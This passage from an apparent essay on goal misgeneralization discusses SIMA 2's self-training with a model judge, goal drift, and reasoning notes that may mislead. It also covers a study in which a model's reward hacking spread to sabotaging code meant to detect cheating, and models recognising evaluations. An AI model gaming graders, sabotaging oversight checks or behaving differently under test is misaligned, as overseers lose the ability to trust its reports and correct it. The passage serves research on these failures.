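The team then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never played. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The team trained the agent on its own scored attempts. At first, SIMA 2 succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but it eventually scored above 50 on all of them. Its average score also rose above that of experienced human players.

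Those scores come from the same kind of judge that supplied the reward, so higher scores could reflect either better play or play that suits the judge. The team also gave a more independent demonstration, in which people instructed the agent by hand. The version trained on self-generated tasks got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The training had therefore improved real skills, though the agent may also have adapted to the judge.

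In another experiment, the team trained SIMA 2 in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds from a description, and tested it in generated natural scenes. SIMA 2 improved on most of the test tasks, which mainly involved finding and reaching things.

In this arrangement, models supply the world, the task and the reward. If the judge misreads an instruction in the same way as the agent, nothing in the loop corrects the mistake. The SIMA team adjusted the judge's scoring rules to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings, but this helps only in situations similar to the recorded ones.

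SIMA 2 still learns differently from the Adaptive Agent. It improved at ASKA because further training changed its weights. It has a short memory of recent events, and the team reports that it struggles with long tasks that require checking the goal. SIMA 2 is therefore evidence that practice in generated worlds can extend a language model's skills, but not that the model can learn new games within an episode.

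### What human text supplies in advance

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text, makes some intended goals much easier to learn. A language model told to "get the coin" already connects "coin" with a kind of object, so it doesn't have to learn the concept from reward. This weakens one reason to expect proxy goals, which is that the intended goal is harder to represent than the proxy.

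Understanding a goal is not enough to reach it. Without gameplay training, the small Gemini model used for SIMA 2 succeeded on only 3.2 per cent of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7 per cent. In this case the understanding of goals generalized further than the skills, as Millidge would expect. But the knowledge that helps a language model understand goals also makes more proxies available to it. A language model could aim to impress its grader, because its training text includes the idea of a grader and many descriptions of people who cheat in tests, whereas a maze agent has no concept of a grader to impress.

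Language models also learn habits from human text before any designer defines a reward. The pull towards useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment may be one of them. Other habits are helpful, such as asking about an ambiguous request, which SIMA 2 can do. Reinforcement learning may strengthen these habits, weaken them or leave them unchanged, depending on how they affect reward.

Developers also train these models in several stages. Brown and Young describe a typical sequence of pretraining, imitation of good examples, and reinforcement learning, first from human feedback and then from automatic checks. They note that developers design some of these stages specifically to instil values. In their maze agents, early goals persisted through later training and could make it harder for new ones to form. If language models behave similarly, values learned early, whether good or bad,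 might survive later training with imperfect graders. Brown and Young present this as a motivation for their work. Their agents were small networks that had learned nothing before the mazes, so extending the result to language models is a guess.

SIMA 2 shows that later training can change what a model has already learned. After gameplay training and reinforcement learning, the model's score fell, in relative terms, by 15.4 per cent on a mathematics test and 19.5 per cent on a science test. The team considers these losses modest. They did not measure whether the training also changed the model's values or caution, and mathematics tests would not reveal such a change.

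Knowledge from human text can also help designers look for proxies. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, researchers had GPT-4 examine runs of the mouse that learned to go to the corner. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4 identified that the training mazes did not distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then put the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare pairs of the mouse's runs, and trained the mouse further on a reward learned from those comparisons.

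This improved the mouse's performance in new mazes for seven sizes of the region where the cheese had appeared during training, but not when the region was a single position. GPT-4's comparisons were also somewhat biased towards the run shown second, which it chose in 56 per cent of pairs, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders. The maze is an easy case because its flaw was already well known and the prompt mentioned the aim of generalizing the goal. A model might still detect that none of the thousand generated services requires the agent to log in, which would give designers a candidate proxy to test.

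### Instructions that compete

An XLand agent receives one goal at a time. A language-model agent may have general rules from its developer, a request from a user, and text from a web page that looks like an instruction. When these conflict, which one it follows depends on its training. A model that follows the wrong one may have misunderstood which instruction has priority, or it may be correctly following badly written instructions. It would resemble the conditional agent, which follows its goal input unless another learned preference interferes, only if it understood the priority correctly and still pursued something else.

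A language-model agent's context grows as it works. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal, then exposed them to competing goals during long tasks. The best agent kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but all the agents drifted to some degree. The drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context. An agent that copies its earlier actions can depart from its goal without acquiring a new one, so drift is weak evidence of a misaligned inner objective.

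The way designers manage an agent's memory can cause failures that look similar. Wang and colleagues trained their agents with only the last three turns in view. When they gave the small model its full history instead, its success rate on a benchmark of customer-service conversations dropped from 22.6 to 9.4 per cent. The model had not learned to use the extra information. Before concluding that an agent has abandoned its goal over a long task, researchers would have to check that it can still do the task with that much text in its context.

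### Reasons that people can read

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives designers a kind of evidence that XLand agents can't provide. An agent that pushes a box aside may write that it is looking for a key. The value of such notes depends on how training produced them.

Part of SIMA 2's training data consisted of successful recordings to which Gemini Pro had later added reasoning. The SIMA Team asked for reasoning that fitted what was visible on the screen. The model therefore learned to produce plausible explanations of good actions, which don't have to match how its own network chooses actions. Some instructions were also written afterwards. People played freely and later described what they had done, so the description could miss what they had been trying to do. In other recordings, one person gave live instructions and another carried them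 out, which ties the words more closely to the actions.

The reflections that Jiang and colleagues train are easier to test, because they affect the next attempt. In one version, the agent keeps only its reflections and forgets the attempts themselves, so anything it learns in one attempt has to reach the next through a few sentences that people can read and change. This version solved 80.5 per cent of Minesweeper boards within three attempts, compared with 74.4 per cent when the agent kept both.

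Researchers could edit the agent's written reflections to separate its beliefs from its goals. For example, they could replace "the left side is safe" with "the right side is safe" and see whether the agent moves accordingly. If it kept doing the same unwanted thing whatever the reflection contained, the cause would have to be in the weights or the prompt. The paper does not report such a test. The reward also trains the agent to write reflections that help its next attempt, not ones that accurately describe the last, so heavy training could produce reflections that work well for the agent but mislead a human reader.

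### When cheating spreads

The work that Brown and Young cite on worrying behaviour after further training includes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways this training had not rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating.

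The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear.

A sceptic can explain the cheating without inner misalignment. The graders rewarded it, so training produced it, and the remedy is better graders. The cheating does score highly under the training reward, which supports this explanation. The sabotage is harder to explain this way because the training tasks did not reward it. The sceptic could reply that the reward strengthened a broad disposition to get around whatever checks the model's work, including a cheating detector, in which case the sabotage would still stem from a faulty reward.

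That reply doesn't fully account for the effect of the instructions. The same kind of cheating earned reward in both versions, yet it spread much further when the instructions forbade it than when they permitted it. A plausible explanation is that pretraining had linked forbidden cheating, but not permitted cheating, with other bad conduct, so rewarding the forbidden kind strengthened the other bad conduct too. If so, the prompt can affect what an agent learns from a reward as well as what it does at the time. Nothing comparable could happen to an agent trained from scratch in XLand, where breaking a rule has no meaning beyond its effect on reward.

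The cheating in the study therefore came from a misspecified reward, and the spread was a failure of generalization. That failure fits the definition of goal misgeneralization only loosely, because the definition assumes a correct training reward. The study also doesn't show that the model contains a learned optimizer, because a changed tendency to act like a dishonest programmer would produce the same results without a stored objective or a search over plans.

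### Models that can recognize training

Language models are closer to the feared case than XLand agents are, most clearly because they can read about training and XLand agents can't. A language model could therefore understand what training rewards, which is one condition for deceptive alignment, without having learned it from the tasks.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of interactions, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. This measures whether a model can tell the difference when asked, but a model may have this ability without using it to decide how to act.

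Generated environments could make it easier for an agent to recognize a test. The services in *Agent World Model* hold a median of 121 records, far fewer than most real shops, and many contain bugs that a real service would probably have fixed. An agent trained on hundreds of these services could learn to respond to such signs, as an XLand agent might respond to an unusual floor colour. Researchers could check for this by varying one sign at a time, for example by filling a shop with 100,000 realistic orders while leaving the task unchanged. If the agent then behaved differently, they would still have to find out whether it had recognized the smaller shop as a test or was just struggling with the larger database.
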